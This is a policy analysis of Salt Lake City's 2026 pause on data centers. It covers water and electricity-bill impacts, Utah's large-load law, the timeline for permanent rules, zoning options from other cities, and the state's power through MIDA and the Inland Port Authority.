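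Petro said in July that she would be happier with a stricter limit, according to KSL's *Salt Lake City sets new daily nonresidential water use cap*. In September the council asked staff to study whether the limit could go lower.

The council could have addressed most of the cooling-water problem without banning data centers, by temporarily extending M-1A's closed-loop requirement to the rest of the city. That rule would not have addressed noise or generators, so the water claim supports a total ban only in combination with the council's other reasons.

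### Drought and the Great Salt Lake

The city has good reason to worry about its water supply. Snow provides 95 percent of Utah's water, and last winter's snowpack was the smallest on record. By September, more than two-thirds of Salt Lake County was in extreme drought. The creeks that usually supply half or more of the city's water ran low, so almost 60 percent of its drinking water this year came from Deer Creek Reservoir, up from 30 to 40 percent in most years.

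In response, the city asked its customers to save 10 million gallons a day during most of the irrigation season. They met 95 percent of that goal, mostly through voluntary cuts, during the state's hottest summer since at least 1895. A data center using the Provo maximum would offset about 0.1 percent of the daily goal, and one using the full 200,000 gallons would offset 2 percent. Residents who had let their lawns go brown might fairly resent the larger amount.

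The Great Salt Lake, a few miles from the site, is another reason for concern. No river flows out of it, so its level depends on how much water reaches it and how much evaporates. In 2022 it fell to a record low. Most of the water that evaporates from a cooling tower upstream never reaches the lake, while much of the water that people use indoors returns through sewage treatment plants.

The Northpoint project's effect on the Great Salt Lake would be too small to measure. The Provo maximum is about 13 acre-feet a year (an acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep), and evaporative cooling at five megawatts would use 50 to 70. The Great Salt Lake Strike Team, a group of Utah researchers and state officials, has estimated that the lake needs several hundred thousand more acre-feet a year to recover.

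Even so, the lake declined because of many separate uses, nearly all of them small relative to the total, and a city can regulate only those within its borders. State lawmakers may soon give cities more guidance. *New legislation sets water targets for Utahns and Great Salt Lake* (Winslow, 2026) reports that a bill introduced in November would set targets for how much water people use and how much goes to the lake.

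### How a new customer changes other people's bills

At Provo's hearings, resident Brandon Larsen told the council that the data center would "undoubtedly raise power bill prices". The developer's representative said it would bring extra revenue to the city-owned power company. Both outcomes are possible, because a large new customer adds to a utility's income and its costs.

Much of a utility's spending is fixed, because it has to pay for its existing power plants and lines however much electricity people use. Suppose those fixed costs are $100 million a year and customers buy one billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents toward fixed costs on each one. If a data center then buys another 100 million kilowatt-hours, and pays for the fuel used to generate them plus six cents each toward fixed costs, it contributes $6 million. That leaves $94 million for the other customers, or 9.4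 cents per kilowatt-hour.

If the utility has to build a power plant and a power line to serve the data center, and they cost $10 million a year, the data center still contributes $6 million. The other customers then have to cover $104 million, and their share rises to 10.4 cents. The effect on their bills depends on whether the grid has spare capacity and how much of any new construction the data center pays for.

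A utility builds for the few hours each year when demand is highest, so a customer that can cut back during those hours costs less to serve. A data center with chillers adds to that peak because it draws the most power on the hottest afternoons.

### What studies of bills have found

One of the broadest studies, published in 2025 by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle, compared American states from 2019 to 2024 and found that electricity prices tended to fall, after inflation, where demand had grown. In Virginia, which has more data centers than any other state, demand rose by about 14 percent and the average price fell by about one cent per kilowatt-hour. In North Dakota, where data centers also contributed to the growth, demand rose by almost 40 percent and the price fell by about three cents.

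These results show that growth has often coincided with lower prices, but they can't establish what prices would have been without data centers. They also cover years when many utilities still had spare capacity.

Virginia's legislative research commission, known as JLARC, found in 2024 that data centers were paying their full share of costs. But it estimated that the power plants and lines needed for continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household bill at the state's largest utility by 2040.

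The strongest evidence that data centers have already raised electricity costs comes from PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand is high. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centers added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for 2025–26.

Utah is unlikely to see a similar jump because Rocky Mountain Power does not buy its capacity in an annual auction. It owns many of its plants, and state regulators set its prices based on its costs. Virginia's forecast is a better warning for Utah, but it concerns thousands of megawatts.

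### Five megawatts on Utah's grid

A data center drawing five megawatts continuously would use 43.8 million kilowatt-hours a year. *Direct Testimony of Kenneth Lee Elder Jr* (Elder, 2026), by Rocky Mountain Power's pricing director, reports that the company's average Utah household uses about 8,630 kilowatt-hours a year and that the company sells about 28.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year in the state. The data center would therefore use as much electricity as 5,075 average households, or 0.15 percent of the company's Utah sales.

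As a rough upper limit, the data center would add about $1.30 a year to an average household's electricity bill. This assumes that Rocky Mountain Power had to spend 10 cents on every kilowatt-hour it supplied to the data center, that the data center paid nothing, and that the company spread the $4.4 million cost evenly over the rest of its Utah sales.

Customers that regularly draw at least one megawatt at less than 46,000 volts pay Schedule 8 prices. The table shows what a data center drawing a constant five megawatts would pay at the Schedule 8 prices that Rocky Mountain Power (2026) filed in August. It assumes seven peak hours each working day, as in the company's schedule for high-voltage customers.

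| Charge | June to September | October to May | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities, on the month's highest demand | $5.15 per kW per month | $5.15 per kW per month | $309,000 |
| Power, on the highest demand in peak hours | $16.84 per kW per month | $14.90 per kW per month | $933,000 |
| Energy in peak hours | 6.24¢ per kWh | 5.52¢ per kWh | $508,000 |
| Energy at other times | 3.17¢ per kWh | 2.81¢ per kWh | $1,025,000 |
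| Total before surcharges | | | About $2.8 million |

Nearly half of the data center's bill depends on its highest 15-minute demand rather than its total energy use. These demand charges help pay for the power plants and wires the utility must keep ready. A steady user gets more kilowatt-hours for the same demand charges, so the data center's average price is only about 6.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Households pay between 8.7 and 12.5 cents for energy alone. This difference doesn't prove that households subsidize large customers, since supplying thousands of separate homes requires many more local wires and transformers.

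Other customers could still pay some of the cost in two ways. One is through the connection to the grid. Business customers below 46,000 volts received an allowance toward their new lines, worth up to a multiple of their expected monthly bill, according to the Utah Public Service Commission's *Rocky Mountain Power’s Proposed Tariff Changes to Electric Service Regulation No. 12* (2023). For the data center in the table, each month's bill counted would add about $230,000 to the maximum allowance. Rocky Mountain Power (2023) proposed to reduce the allowance to the cost of a meter for customers above 25,000 kilovolt-amperes (roughly 25 megawatts). Qlevr's project would be well below that size.

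The other is the energy balancing account, which adjusts bills when fuel and purchased power cost more or less than the regular prices cover. Shareholders absorbed 30 percent of the difference until the legislature ended that arrangement in 2016, according to Kiowa County Press' *Changes are coming to Utah power company's contracts with AI centers*. If a new data center forced the company to buy expensive power on hot afternoons, all its customers would share the extra cost.

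Residents would have trouble noticing either effect. Elder proposed a balancing account change that would cut household bills by 10.6 percent from July 2026. In August, after a separate rate case, the company raised household energy prices by 4 to 6 percent. The Northpoint project could plausibly add at most about 0.1 percent.

### Whether the large-load law would apply

Utah passed a law in 2025 to keep very large electricity customers from raising other people's bills. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Sandall, told Deseret News (2025) that data centers were "very hard to service" under the state's normal system of regulated monopolies. An early draft covered customers above 50 megawatts. The threshold rose to 100 megawatts in the Utah Legislature's *Electric Utility Amendments* (2025) and is the same in the Utah Code's *Large-Scale Electric Service Requirements*.

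The law applies when a customer requests new service that it expects to reach 100 megawatts within five years, or an increase of that size. The customer negotiates its own contract and must pay all the additional costs of its service, including new plants and lines. State regulators can approve the contract only if existing customers bear none of those costs. The utility must also keep separate accounts for these customers. Rocky Mountain Power announced its first major agreement under the law in February, and Utah Business (2026) reported that the agreement would protect existing customers from additional costs.

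Qlevr's five-megawatt project would be one-twentieth of the minimum size the law covers, so it would pay ordinary electricity prices, and nobody would have to show that it covered its own costs. This hardly matters for one small data center. But the law applies to each request separately, so 20 unrelated five-megawatt data centers would also be exempt, even though together they would need as much power as a customer the law covers.

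The council's claim about bills is strongest for a single data center just under the threshold. At 99 megawatts, it would use about 3 percent of the electricity that Rocky Mountain Power sells in Utah, and the upper limit calculated above would be about $26 a year per household. The true figure would be much lower, because the data center would pay for most or all of what it used, but the possible effect on bills would still be large enough for regulators to examine. Regulators must review the law by the end of October 2027 and could recommend a lower threshold.

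A ban in one city is a poor way to control electricity prices because Rocky Mountain Power charges its household customers the same rates throughout Utah. If Qlevr moved its project to a suburb, Salt Lake City residents would see the same effect on their bills, and the suburb would collect the property tax. Far larger projects are also going ahead outside the council's jurisdiction. Officials in Juab County, south of Provo, have approved a campus that could need up to 750 megawatts from the same grid, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *A Utah county OK'd a data center campus* (2026). That is 150 times the upper estimate for Northpoint.

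## Writing permanent rules before the pause expires

Salt Lake City has just enough time to replace the pause with permanent rules, provided staff finish a draft by about mid-January. The council's previous temporary regulation, the March 2026 limit on water use, became permanent only five days before it expired, even though staff already had the text when they started. This time they have to set standards for energy, noise, heat and lighting at data centers, a land use the zoning tables have never included. Local news outlets had reported no draft, hearing date or timetable by early December.

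### How a draft becomes law

City staff write the proposal, and the mayor can formally start the process, as Mendenhall did for the water limit. The planning commission then holds its hearing. Utah Code's *Preparation and adoption of land use regulation* (2026) also requires the commission to consider certain written objections filed before the hearing and to send them to the council with its recommendation.

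The commission can't block a proposal by opposing it, and it may not be able to block one by stalling either. The council took up the Lone Peak Lofts rezone, for example, after the commission recommended against it in April. On stalling, the equivalent law for counties, Utah Code's *Preparation and adoption of land use regulation* (2025), lets a council treat a late recommendation as a negative one if a local ordinance provides for that. The rule for cities is probably the same.

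Salt Lake City takes steps that are not on the state's list. For the water limit, staff emailed neighborhood organizations and posted the proposal online during the 45-day comment period, according to the city. The council later held a briefing, where staff explained the text and answered members' questions, and scheduled its own public hearing.

The city did not mail notices about the water limit to individual owners, because the limit applied citywide rather than to a particular site. It would probably handle data center rules the same way, so people on 2200 West, who have twice learned late about a large project across the road, may not get a letter.

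### How the water limit became permanent

The water limit began much as the data center pause did. In March 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought an 833,000-square-foot warehouse west of the airport to turn into a detention center. Mendenhall proposed the water rule on a Monday, and the council passed it the next day after a long closed session with city attorneys, KSL reported.

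Until then, the city's water limit had exempted all government uses. The temporary rule kept the exemption only for those that mainly provide social services, so the limit would apply to the detention center, which would far exceed it. Stephen Otterstrom, who lives on the west side, called the rule a needed "speed bump" but said it should not be the city's only option.

The permanent text reached the council in July. Members asked whether the 200,000-gallon limit on nonresidential water use was too generous, according to KSL's *Salt Lake City wants to limit nonresidential water use to 200,000 gallons*. Laura Briefer, who runs the city's public utilities department, told them that most industries could already operate within the limit and that oil refining was a rare exception. The zoning code did not define "social services", and planning director Nick Norris said the city was relying on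 the dictionary definition.

ICE's plan fell through over the summer, after the city and others had sued. The council still voted unanimously in September to make the limit permanent, because the drought was a separate reason to act. Data center rules could also outlast the Qlevr dispute. If Qlevr withdrew or won the right to build, the city would still need rules for the next applicant.

The council passed the text on time without settling whether the limit should be lower. It also ordered a study that could lead to a stricter limit as early as 2027, KSL reported. The council could handle data centers similarly, by adopting whatever staff can finish before May and leaving harder questions for later.

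### Fitting the steps into 180 days

The table applies the water limit's schedule to the data center pause. The water limit's dates come from Salt Lake City and KSL.

| Step | Water limit, 2026 | Day | Same day of the data center pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council passes the temporary regulation | 24 March | 0 | 17 November 2026 |
| Mayor starts the permanent amendment | 31 March | 7 | 24 November |
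| Comment period opens | 2 April | 9 | 26 November |
| Comment period closes | 17 May | 54 | 10 January 2027 |
| Planning commission hearing | 27 May | 64 | 20 January |
| Council briefing | July | About 120 | Mid-March |
| Council hearing | 18 August (as scheduled) | 147 | 13 April |
| Council vote | 15 September | 175 | 11 May |
| Temporary regulation expires | 20 September | 180 | 16 May |

Staff could not realistically have kept to this schedule, because they would have needed a full draft ready for public comment on 26 November, which was Thanksgiving and nine days after the vote.

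The easiest place to save time is at the council. The water amendment waited about eight weeks between the commission's hearing and the council's briefing, then another eight for a vote. The council can move faster. According to Scholl, it held a briefing on the Lone Peak rezone on 25 August and planned a hearing for 22 September, with a vote possible on 6 October, six weeks after the briefing.

If the data center rules also took three weeks to get from the commission to the council and six weeks at the council, the commission would have to hold its hearing by about 10 March for a vote on 11 May. The comment period would have to open by about 14 January, which would give staff eight weeks, including the holidays, to write the draft.

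The pause leaves little time to write rules on a subject this technical. Tucson, Arizona, spent a year on its data center rules, with four public meetings and an advisory committee, according to AZ Luminaria, a local news outlet. Salt Lake City could save time by shortening its comment period or skipping the council's own hearing, if city ordinances allow it, but that would be awkward because public input was one of the council's reasons for the pause.

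If the draft runs late, the council could take the simpler option of making the pause's text permanent, as it did with the water rule. Staff already have the wording, which leaves data centers out of the tables for manufacturing and business park districts. Keeping it would be close to a permanent citywide ban, but the council asked staff for "mitigation measures", which are useful only if the city plans to allow some data centers.

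Salt Lake County is also writing permanent rules for its unincorporated land and wanted to hear from residents before drafting them, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Salt Lake County hit pause on data centers* (2026). City and county land are mixed together in Northpoint, so if the two governments chose different rules, a data center could be legal on one lot but not on the lot next to it.

### If the pause expires first

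If the council has adopted no new rules by 16 May, a developer could apply under the old zoning the next day. The city's best defense would be the pending-ordinance exception, which applies when a zoning change is already under way.

Logan's council discussed this situation before passing its own 180-day ban on 30 June. Council member Jeannie Simmonds asked whether the city could keep working on permanent rules past the deadline if a draft had reached the planning commission. City attorney Craig Carlston said it could, according to Logan Municipal Council's *Special Meeting Minutes for June 30, 2026* (2026). The ban had to end after 180 days, he said, but the proposed rules might apply to applications filed after the city began changing its code. Logan's ban runs out around the end of December, so the city may have to rely on this advice months before Salt Lake City does.

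Salt Lake City could use the same approach, but generally for only 180 days from the formal start of the change. If the city started on 24 November, acting as quickly as it did on the water limit, the exception would last just a week longer than the pause. If it started on 14 January, with a finished draft, the exception would last until 13 July.

The later start is better for the city, because the pause already blocks new applications in the meantime. Waiting until after 16 May would be a mistake, because any application completed between the end of the pause and the start of the new rules would have a right to be reviewed under the old ones.

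The draft would also need to be specific. Under the Utah Code, a pending change can hold back an application only if it would prohibit approval of that application as submitted. A draft that set a minimum distance from homes would hold back an application for a data center within that distance, but a general promise to regulate noise probably would not hold back any application.

### Restricting where data centers can go

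Permanent rules could affect Qlevr's project only if its permit application was incomplete on 17 November and the existing agreement does not preserve the old zoning. The effect would then depend on the kind of rule the council chose.

One option is to allow data centers only in certain districts. Mesa, another Arizona city, drafted an ordinance that would allow them only in its general and heavy industrial districts, according to Citizen Portal, a website that publishes automated summaries of public meetings. Owners elsewhere would have three years to apply for a waiver, which would stay with the land until someone rezoned it.

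In Salt Lake City, a similar rule might still allow data centers in one of the older manufacturing districts but no longer in the business park district or M-1A. Qlevr could not then build one on the Northpoint site. A waiver like Mesa's could undo much of the rule's effect, because the owner of a campus advertised as "Data Center Capable" would be an obvious applicant.

Another choice is a minimum distance. In August 2026, Tucson's council required large data centers to be at least half a mile from residential zones and schools and 1,000 feet from commercial zones. Some residents told the council that half a mile was too close, AZ Luminaria reported.

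Half a mile would be more than enough to exclude the Qlevr site. A circle of that radius around a single house covers about 500 acres, more than the 434-acre Scannell campus. Even 1,000 feet, the distance Salt Lake City already uses for slaughterhouses and truck freight terminals, would probably be enough. Qlevr's Minnesota lot is 13.9 acres, and a square lot of that size is less than 800 feet across.

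The starting point for measuring a setback would matter as much as the distance. Tucson measures from residential zones, but Salt Lake City would need to measure from the houses themselves to protect homes on agricultural land. A setback fits the council's finding about physical harm better than any other possible rule because noise and exhaust both weaken with distance. A ban by district would block data centers even on business park land with no homes nearby.

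In September, the city council in Spanish Fork, south of Provo, changed the zoning to allow a data center at the mouth of Spanish Fork Canyon. Days later, the developer, Volition, chose a warehouse site near Utah Lake instead, farther from the city's residential areas. Residents had objected to the canyon site, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Removing the ‘anxiety’* (2026).

A zoning change like Spanish Fork's would not have helped people on 2200 West, because the old rules already allowed a data center there. But Volition's decision shows that a developer may give up a legal site when neighbors object and a suitable alternative exists. If Salt Lake City's permanent rules allow data centers on some land well away from homes, Petro will have somewhere to suggest when she asks Qlevr to move. Persuading Qlevr would be harder if the city banned data centers everywhere.

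### Limiting size

On 28 April 2026, Provo's council adopted its 50-megawatt limit by five votes to one and removed on-site power generation from the permitted uses. Nielson reported that council member Travis Hoban expected the limit to reduce other problems too, because a smaller data center would hum less and need fewer backup generators.

A 50-megawatt limit would not affect Qlevr, whose building would probably draw three to five megawatts. To exclude Qlevr, Salt Lake City would have to set the limit below three megawatts. That would allow only data centers little larger than Flexential's, which has 2.65 megawatts for its servers and has attracted far less attention. Size limits are better suited to restricting the massive data centers that Mendenhall described.

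Two other parts of Provo's rules would apply to a building like Qlevr's. Data centers there must use cooling that does not evaporate water, as Qlevr already plans to do in Indiana and Minnesota. They also cannot discharge water into the city's sewers. If Qlevr had to drain its cooling loop occasionally, it might have to truck the water away.

At the same time, Provo dropped its plan to require an independent environmental study for data centers above five megawatts. It decided the study was unnecessary once it had prohibited the main sources of air pollution and water use. The decision makes less sense for noise, which depends on the cooling equipment and the distance to the nearest house.

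Any of these rules also needs a definition of a data center. A member of the Provo Planning Commission asked when a server rack in an office becomes one. Mesa's planners first proposed a test based on 10 percent of a building's components, then switched to the total floor area on the site. If Salt Lake City's staff want the rules to apply to projects like Qlevr's, their definition will have to cover a building of about 55,000 square feet, which a definition written for the largest data centers might exclude.

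### Approving projects one at a time

The council could also require its own approval for each data center. Provo's council did this before it adopted the size limit. In March, it refused to rezone land for a data center that would have started at five megawatts, because it wanted to finish an economic plan for the city before making a long-term decision about the land.

Becky Bogdin, who cast the only vote against Provo's April amendments, asked why the city needed more detailed rules if the council could refuse any project. Hannah Salzl, a city planner, replied that the rules tell developers in advance which proposals the council will consider. Written limits save developers from preparing hopeless applications, but the council's power to refuse gives residents the most protection.

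Tucson requires developers of large data centers to meet written standards, hold neighborhood and public hearings, and then obtain the city council's approval. Kevin Dahl, a council member, said he was comfortable with the rules because "we have discretion", and that the current council would reject any application for a very large data center.

For Northpoint, this would have been the biggest change from the old rules. Qlevr would have had to explain its project in public, as it did in Indiana and Minnesota, and the council could have rejected the project or required quieter equipment. Residents would have learned about the project when Qlevr applied. It applied for the building permit five months before the first press report.

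Salt Lake City could change data centers from a permitted use to a conditional use in its zoning tables. Utah law generally requires a city to approve a conditional use if reasonable conditions can deal with its likely harms, so if Qlevr offered a sound wall and cleaner generators, the city might have to approve its project. A requirement to rezone the land, like Provo's, would give the council much more freedom to refuse.

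### Setting standards for noise, generators and water

The council's instructions to staff emphasize mitigation, and equipment standards are the most direct way to achieve it. Tucson requires a noise study and a plan for reducing noise. Developers there must also show that they have enough energy and water, and they must use batteries before starting generators during an outage.

Batteries could carry a data center through a short outage without diesel exhaust, but the operator would still run the generators for tests, which is when most people hear them, so Salt Lake City would need separate limits on testing hours. It would also need a noise standard that covers low tones and applies at the nearest house, since the hum of cooling fans is the most likely long-term nuisance.

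These standards would probably not have stopped Qlevr's project. The company has already proposed a wall around the generators at its Minnesota site, and extra sound control would be a modest part of a $105 million budget. The standards could still be the most valuable part of the permanent rules for residents who expect the building to go up anyway.

Enforcement is the main weakness. Elena Ortiz, who spoke at Tucson's hearing, wanted operators to monitor noise continuously and report violations. When the vice mayor asked whether the city could check compliance, city manager Tim Thomure said it was not equipped to but could be, perhaps at the operator's expense. Salt Lake City could also charge operators for these checks, since the Utah Code allows inspection and regulation fees that do not exceed the reasonable cost of the work.

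Tucson's council returned to the subject within seven weeks, voting 4 to 3 on 22 September to lower the threshold in its ordinance on large water users from 10,000 to 8,500 hundred cubic feet a month (De Leon, 2026, *Tucson council lowers water-use trigger for big users in 4-3 vote*). Residents had asked for much bigger changes (Casanova, 2026, *Tucson City Council tightens large water user rules slightly*). The new threshold is about 209,000 gallons a day, almost the same as the amount at which Salt Lake City prohibits a use.

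The Tucson council also ordered tougher rules within 120 days, which would be by 20 January 2027. If those rules are ready on time, Salt Lake City's staff could still borrow from them. Neither city's reported rules would help much with heat and lighting, two items on the staff's list.

### Adding conditions to a single rezone

The council's August straw poll on the Lone Peak Lofts land is an example of a narrower method. Aaron Barlow, a senior city planner, had told members they could approve the rezone with a condition barring data centers, according to Scholl. The council had not yet formally voted, and it is unclear whether it has since approved the rezone.

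A condition like this is quick, needs no citywide policy, and is easy to defend when the applicant agrees to it, as Lone Peak did. But it would not have helped against Qlevr, which needed no rezone.

The city is still handling the request to apply M-1A to 80 vacant acres nearby that it annexed in 2025. If the council decides on that request before the permanent rules are ready, it could attach the same condition, which would keep data centers off that land even if the pause expired with nothing to replace it.

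## The state's power over local data center decisions

The Utah Legislature could override Salt Lake City's pause, or the permanent rules that follow it, by changing state law. That looks unlikely for now, because state lawmakers promised local governments more say over data centers throughout November 2026. No state body appears to control zoning at the Northpoint site. In Box Elder County, northwest of the city, commissioners gave a state agency control of the land for Stratos, a far larger project, and the county's later data center ban does not apply there.

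### Where a city's zoning power comes from

Utah cities can zone land because the legislature gave them that power. State law also limits it, for example by ending temporary rules after 180 days and protecting complete applications. The legislature can add more limits by passing new laws. It could treat data centers as it has treated large cryptocurrency mines, which cities cannot exclude from industrial zones.

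Salt Lake City has already challenged the state's power over local land use in court and lost. In 2018, the legislature created the Utah Inland Port Authority to develop a freight hub on about 16,000 acres. Roughly 13,000 of those acres were in Salt Lake City, covering about a fifth of the city. The law required the city and two neighboring communities to allow an inland port in their zoning. The city sued in 2019, arguing that the state had unfairly singled out three communities and taken over a municipal function.

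In *Salt Lake City v. Utah Inland Port Authority*, a unanimous Utah Supreme Court upheld the zoning requirements as constitutional (Lee, 2022). The court found that the state had a reasonable purpose in treating the three communities differently, because it expected the port to bring jobs and trade. The city also relied on the Ripper Clause of the Utah Constitution, which forbids the legislature to delegate municipal functions to a special commission. The court held that the clause does not restrict direct orders to cities, and that the legislature had told the cities what to allow without letting the port authority write their zoning.

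A law requiring cities to allow data centers in industrial districts would also be a direct order, so it would probably survive a similar challenge. The city would have a better case against a law that let a state board zone land for data centers without local consent. The outcome would still be uncertain, because the court declined to define "municipal function" or "special commission."

The mayor and council objected to the ruling at the time, saying in Salt Lake City's *Mayor, City Council Issue Joint Statement* that the legislature should not be able to "unilaterally change municipal land uses it does not agree with". Mike Schultz, then the House majority leader, welcomed the ruling in a statement published by the Utah Attorney General (2022). Schultz, now speaker of the House, has since been more supportive of local control, at least over data centers.

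### How the Stratos project left county control

Utah's Military Installation Development Authority, or MIDA, is a state body founded in 2007 to support the military and promote economic development. It can take over land-use decisions in its project areas, but it can enter an area only with local approval, Deseret News reported. Its work now includes major developments at ski resorts. The governor appoints five of its board members, and the Senate president and House speaker appoint one each.

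Stratos is a proposed data center campus near the northern tip of the Great Salt Lake, backed by the celebrity investor Kevin O'Leary. County officials said it could cover roughly 20,000 acres, according to Utah Public Radio's *Box Elder County passes moratorium on future data centers*. Knox (2026), in *Utah lawmakers get a primer on data centers*, put the planned area at 40,000 acres.

In May 2026, Box Elder County's three commissioners approved an interlocal agreement, a contract between governments, that gave MIDA land-use authority over the Stratos area for 50 years, so county zoning no longer applied there. On 10 June, the commissioners passed a 180-day moratorium on new data centers, but it did not cover Stratos. The county explained that MIDA projects "do not go through the standard local land use approval processes", FOX 13 News reported. The county's permanent ban on large data centers,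 adopted on 2 December, does not affect Stratos either.

Box Elder County Commissioner Lee Perry has said the county could do little to block the project in May. It had no rules for data centers and had never zoned large parts of its unincorporated land, according to KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers*. This explains some of the commissioners' difficulty, but not why they waited until June to pass a moratorium when Iron County had passed one in May. If Box Elder County had done the same before signing the agreement, it would at least have had time to write rules and a stronger position in talks with MIDA.

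Salt Lake City is better placed to keep control over data centers. It has detailed zoning, and the state's Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA) would need local approval to take over land in Northpoint. The city council is unlikely to give that approval, since it has just voted 6–0 for a 180-day pause on data centers.

### Objections to the process and MIDA's defense

Opponents of Stratos worry about air pollution and the Great Salt Lake, but many of their complaints are about how officials approved the project. One critic told Deseret News that the dispute had become "a governance debate". At the meeting where commissioners passed the moratorium, Brigette Cottam asked why they had not acted when it could have made a difference. Stewardship Utah, an advocacy group, surveyed more than 500 registered voters in the county and found that over 70 percent opposed building the data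 center.

A residents' group called Box Elder Accountability Referendum proposed two referendums on the decision and went to court when the county rejected both. According to *A fight over one word* (Banta, 2026), the case depends partly on whether the commissioners' decisions were "administrative". Utah voters can generally hold a referendum on a new law or policy, but not on an administrative decision that applies an existing one. The parties also disagree about whether the county's consent is "irrevocable". If it is, a vote against the agreement might not return the land to county control.

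The case was still pending in mid-September. In a separate lawsuit, the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and five anonymous residents accused officials of violating residents' civil rights by denying them a vote. KSL's *Box Elder County data center plans quietly edging ahead* reported three lawsuits over the project around the beginning of October.

MIDA's main defense is that it did not impose itself on the county. J. Stuart Adams, the Senate president and chair of MIDA's board, argued that the agency can act only after local officials do and that it works as an extension of local government. A spokesperson, Kristin Kenney Williams, said MIDA "is not a policymaker" and must follow state law. At least one resident who opposed the data center still praised the commissioners for respecting landowners' right to sell.

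The county did consent, but three commissioners made a decision that lasts 50 years, and residents who disagree may have no way to reverse it. State officials outside MIDA also have limited influence. Governor Spencer Cox's June executive order tells state agencies to protect the Great Salt Lake when making decisions about data centers, but the local news site TownLift (2026) reported that the order does not apply to MIDA because the agency is independent.

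In August, Cox accused MIDA of "mission creep" and called for major reform, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Box Elder data center process was ‘not good,’ Gov. Cox says* (2026). By then MIDA had paused its own work on Stratos because of the lawsuits, but O'Leary said his company was still pursuing permits.

### State bodies near Northpoint

The Inland Port Authority is the most relevant state body because its land takes up much of the city's northwest. Reporting has not established whether the Qlevr project's site is inside the port's boundary. The location may make little difference to the pause, because the court found that the law did not give the authority zoning power, though it upheld the law's requirement that cities allow an inland port. A data center is not a freight hub, so the council can probably ban data centers on port land too.

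There is no public evidence that MIDA has a project area covering the Qlevr site. But MIDA works with the Utah National Guard, which has an air base at the neighboring airport, so a MIDA project nearby is conceivable. The state's only known role in Qlevr's project is the air permit for its generators.

### Data centers in the 2026 elections

Adams lost the Republican primary for his Senate seat in June, after Stratos became a central issue in the race. Perry and Boyd Bingham, another Box Elder County commissioner, lost their primaries the same month. The November election gave the county commission two new members (Marchant, 2026, *After data center controversy*). When they take office in January, they will inherit an agreement that they did not approve and may be unable to undo.

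The clearest political damage came in the primaries, where the Box Elder incumbents lost, but KSL described data centers as apparently one of the key local issues of the whole election year. Legislators of both parties now have a reason to be seen acting on them, and few have an obvious reason to side with a developer against a city.

### What state leaders want to change

Earlier in November, Schultz told the editorial board of Deseret News and KSL that it would be a "huge mistake" to leave decisions on new data centers to MIDA, according to KSL's *A 'huge mistake'*. In May, he had called Stratos "ultimately a local decision" and supported a referendum. As House speaker, he appoints a member of MIDA's board and has great influence over which bills advance.

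Lawmakers presented a draft policy for regulating data centers on 18 November, the day after Salt Lake City's vote (Winslow, 2026, *New policies to regulate Utah data centers unveiled by lawmakers*). The working group behind the changes wants to prioritize local control and reduce tax incentives, according to *Utahns don’t want data centers, but they are coming* (Banta, 2026). One lawmaker told reporters that "data centers will happen" but that the state could make sure it got only the best projects.

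At least three bills were in preparation for the 2027 session:

- A draft bill would limit MIDA's power and set rules for data center development, according to KPCW's *Proposed bill could limit MIDA power in Utah* (2026).
- Representative Doug Owens, a Democrat, planned to require environmental impact studies before construction.
- Representative Paul Cutler, a Republican, was drafting guidelines, including strict ones on water, for data centers that want state incentives.

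It is unclear whether the sponsors had formally filed any of these by early December, or whether the drafts would stop a city from banning data centers.

Limiting MIDA would not necessarily give cities more power. Cox wants the governor's office to have a larger role in development decisions. A 2025 bill he supported would have created a state agency with significant powers over large projects, but it never reached a floor vote. If the legislature moved MIDA's authority to the governor, local governments could still lose control of a site once they had agreed to a project.

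State rules may also leave out small data centers like Qlevr's. In August, lawmakers were considering how to define a large data center in law. Cutler said small data centers affect their surroundings much less than those of 100 megawatts or more (Banta, 2026, *What counts as a large data center?*). A state law with a 100-megawatt threshold would not cover the Northpoint project.

Cutting incentives would not affect the Northpoint project much either. In a briefing to lawmakers, Shon Hiatt noted that Utah's sales tax exemption for data centers applies only to those with at least 150,000 square feet. A 55,000-square-foot building would not qualify, so the city should still receive its share of sales tax on the servers.

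### The 2027 session and the end of the pause

The Utah Legislature's annual session begins on the Tuesday after the third Monday in January and lasts 45 days, not counting federal holidays. The 2027 session runs from 19 January to 5 March. New laws normally take effect 60 days after the session ends, so most should start around 5 May, 11 days before the pause expires. A bill can take effect sooner if two-thirds of the members of each house vote for it.

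The table compares the legislature's calendar with the latest dates by which the city could comfortably finish its own steps.

| Date in 2027 | Legislature | Salt Lake City |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | | Comment period on a draft opens |
| 19 January | Session begins | |
| 5 March | Session ends | |
| 10 March | | Planning commission hearing |
| 5 May | Most new laws take effect | |
| 11 May | | Council votes on permanent rules |
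| 16 May | | Pause expires |

City staff will have to draft the rules before they know what the state will do. But the council can revise the draft after the planning commission has finished with it, and by then the legislative session will have ended. The council should therefore have about two months to adjust the rules to any new state law.

### If the state sets minimum standards

If a major bill passes, it seems most likely to set minimum standards, adding to those the state already has. A 2026 law requires new large data centers to tell the state before construction how much water they expect to use and to report their actual use every year, according to the Utah House of Representatives. New standards could require environmental studies or limit water use, while leaving each city free to set stricter rules.

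This would help Salt Lake City most with large projects. State experts could study water supply, air quality and other subjects that city staff would struggle to cover in 180 days. But if the standards applied only above 100 megawatts, the city would still have to write its own rules for a building like Qlevr's, covering generators, noise and distance from homes.

### If the state overrides local bans

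An override would probably require cities to allow data centers that meet state standards, at least in some industrial zones. It could end the pause early if it took effect before 16 May, but it would be a greater threat to the city's permanent rules. A citywide ban would be invalid, though limits on noise or a minimum distance from homes might remain valid, depending on the wording.

Few state leaders were arguing for an override in November. Pressure to override cities could grow if many of them adopted permanent bans, because lawmakers expect data centers to come to Utah and developers would have fewer places to build. Salt Lake City could reduce the risk by allowing data centers on some suitable land, which would make it harder to accuse the city of excluding the industry.

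### If nothing passes

Lawmakers could also fail to agree. House leaders declined to advance a 2026 bill that would have required the governor's approval for the kind of tax financing MIDA uses, and Cox's earlier proposals failed too. The election losses make some action more likely this time, but a 45-day session leaves little time for a long dispute over who should control development.

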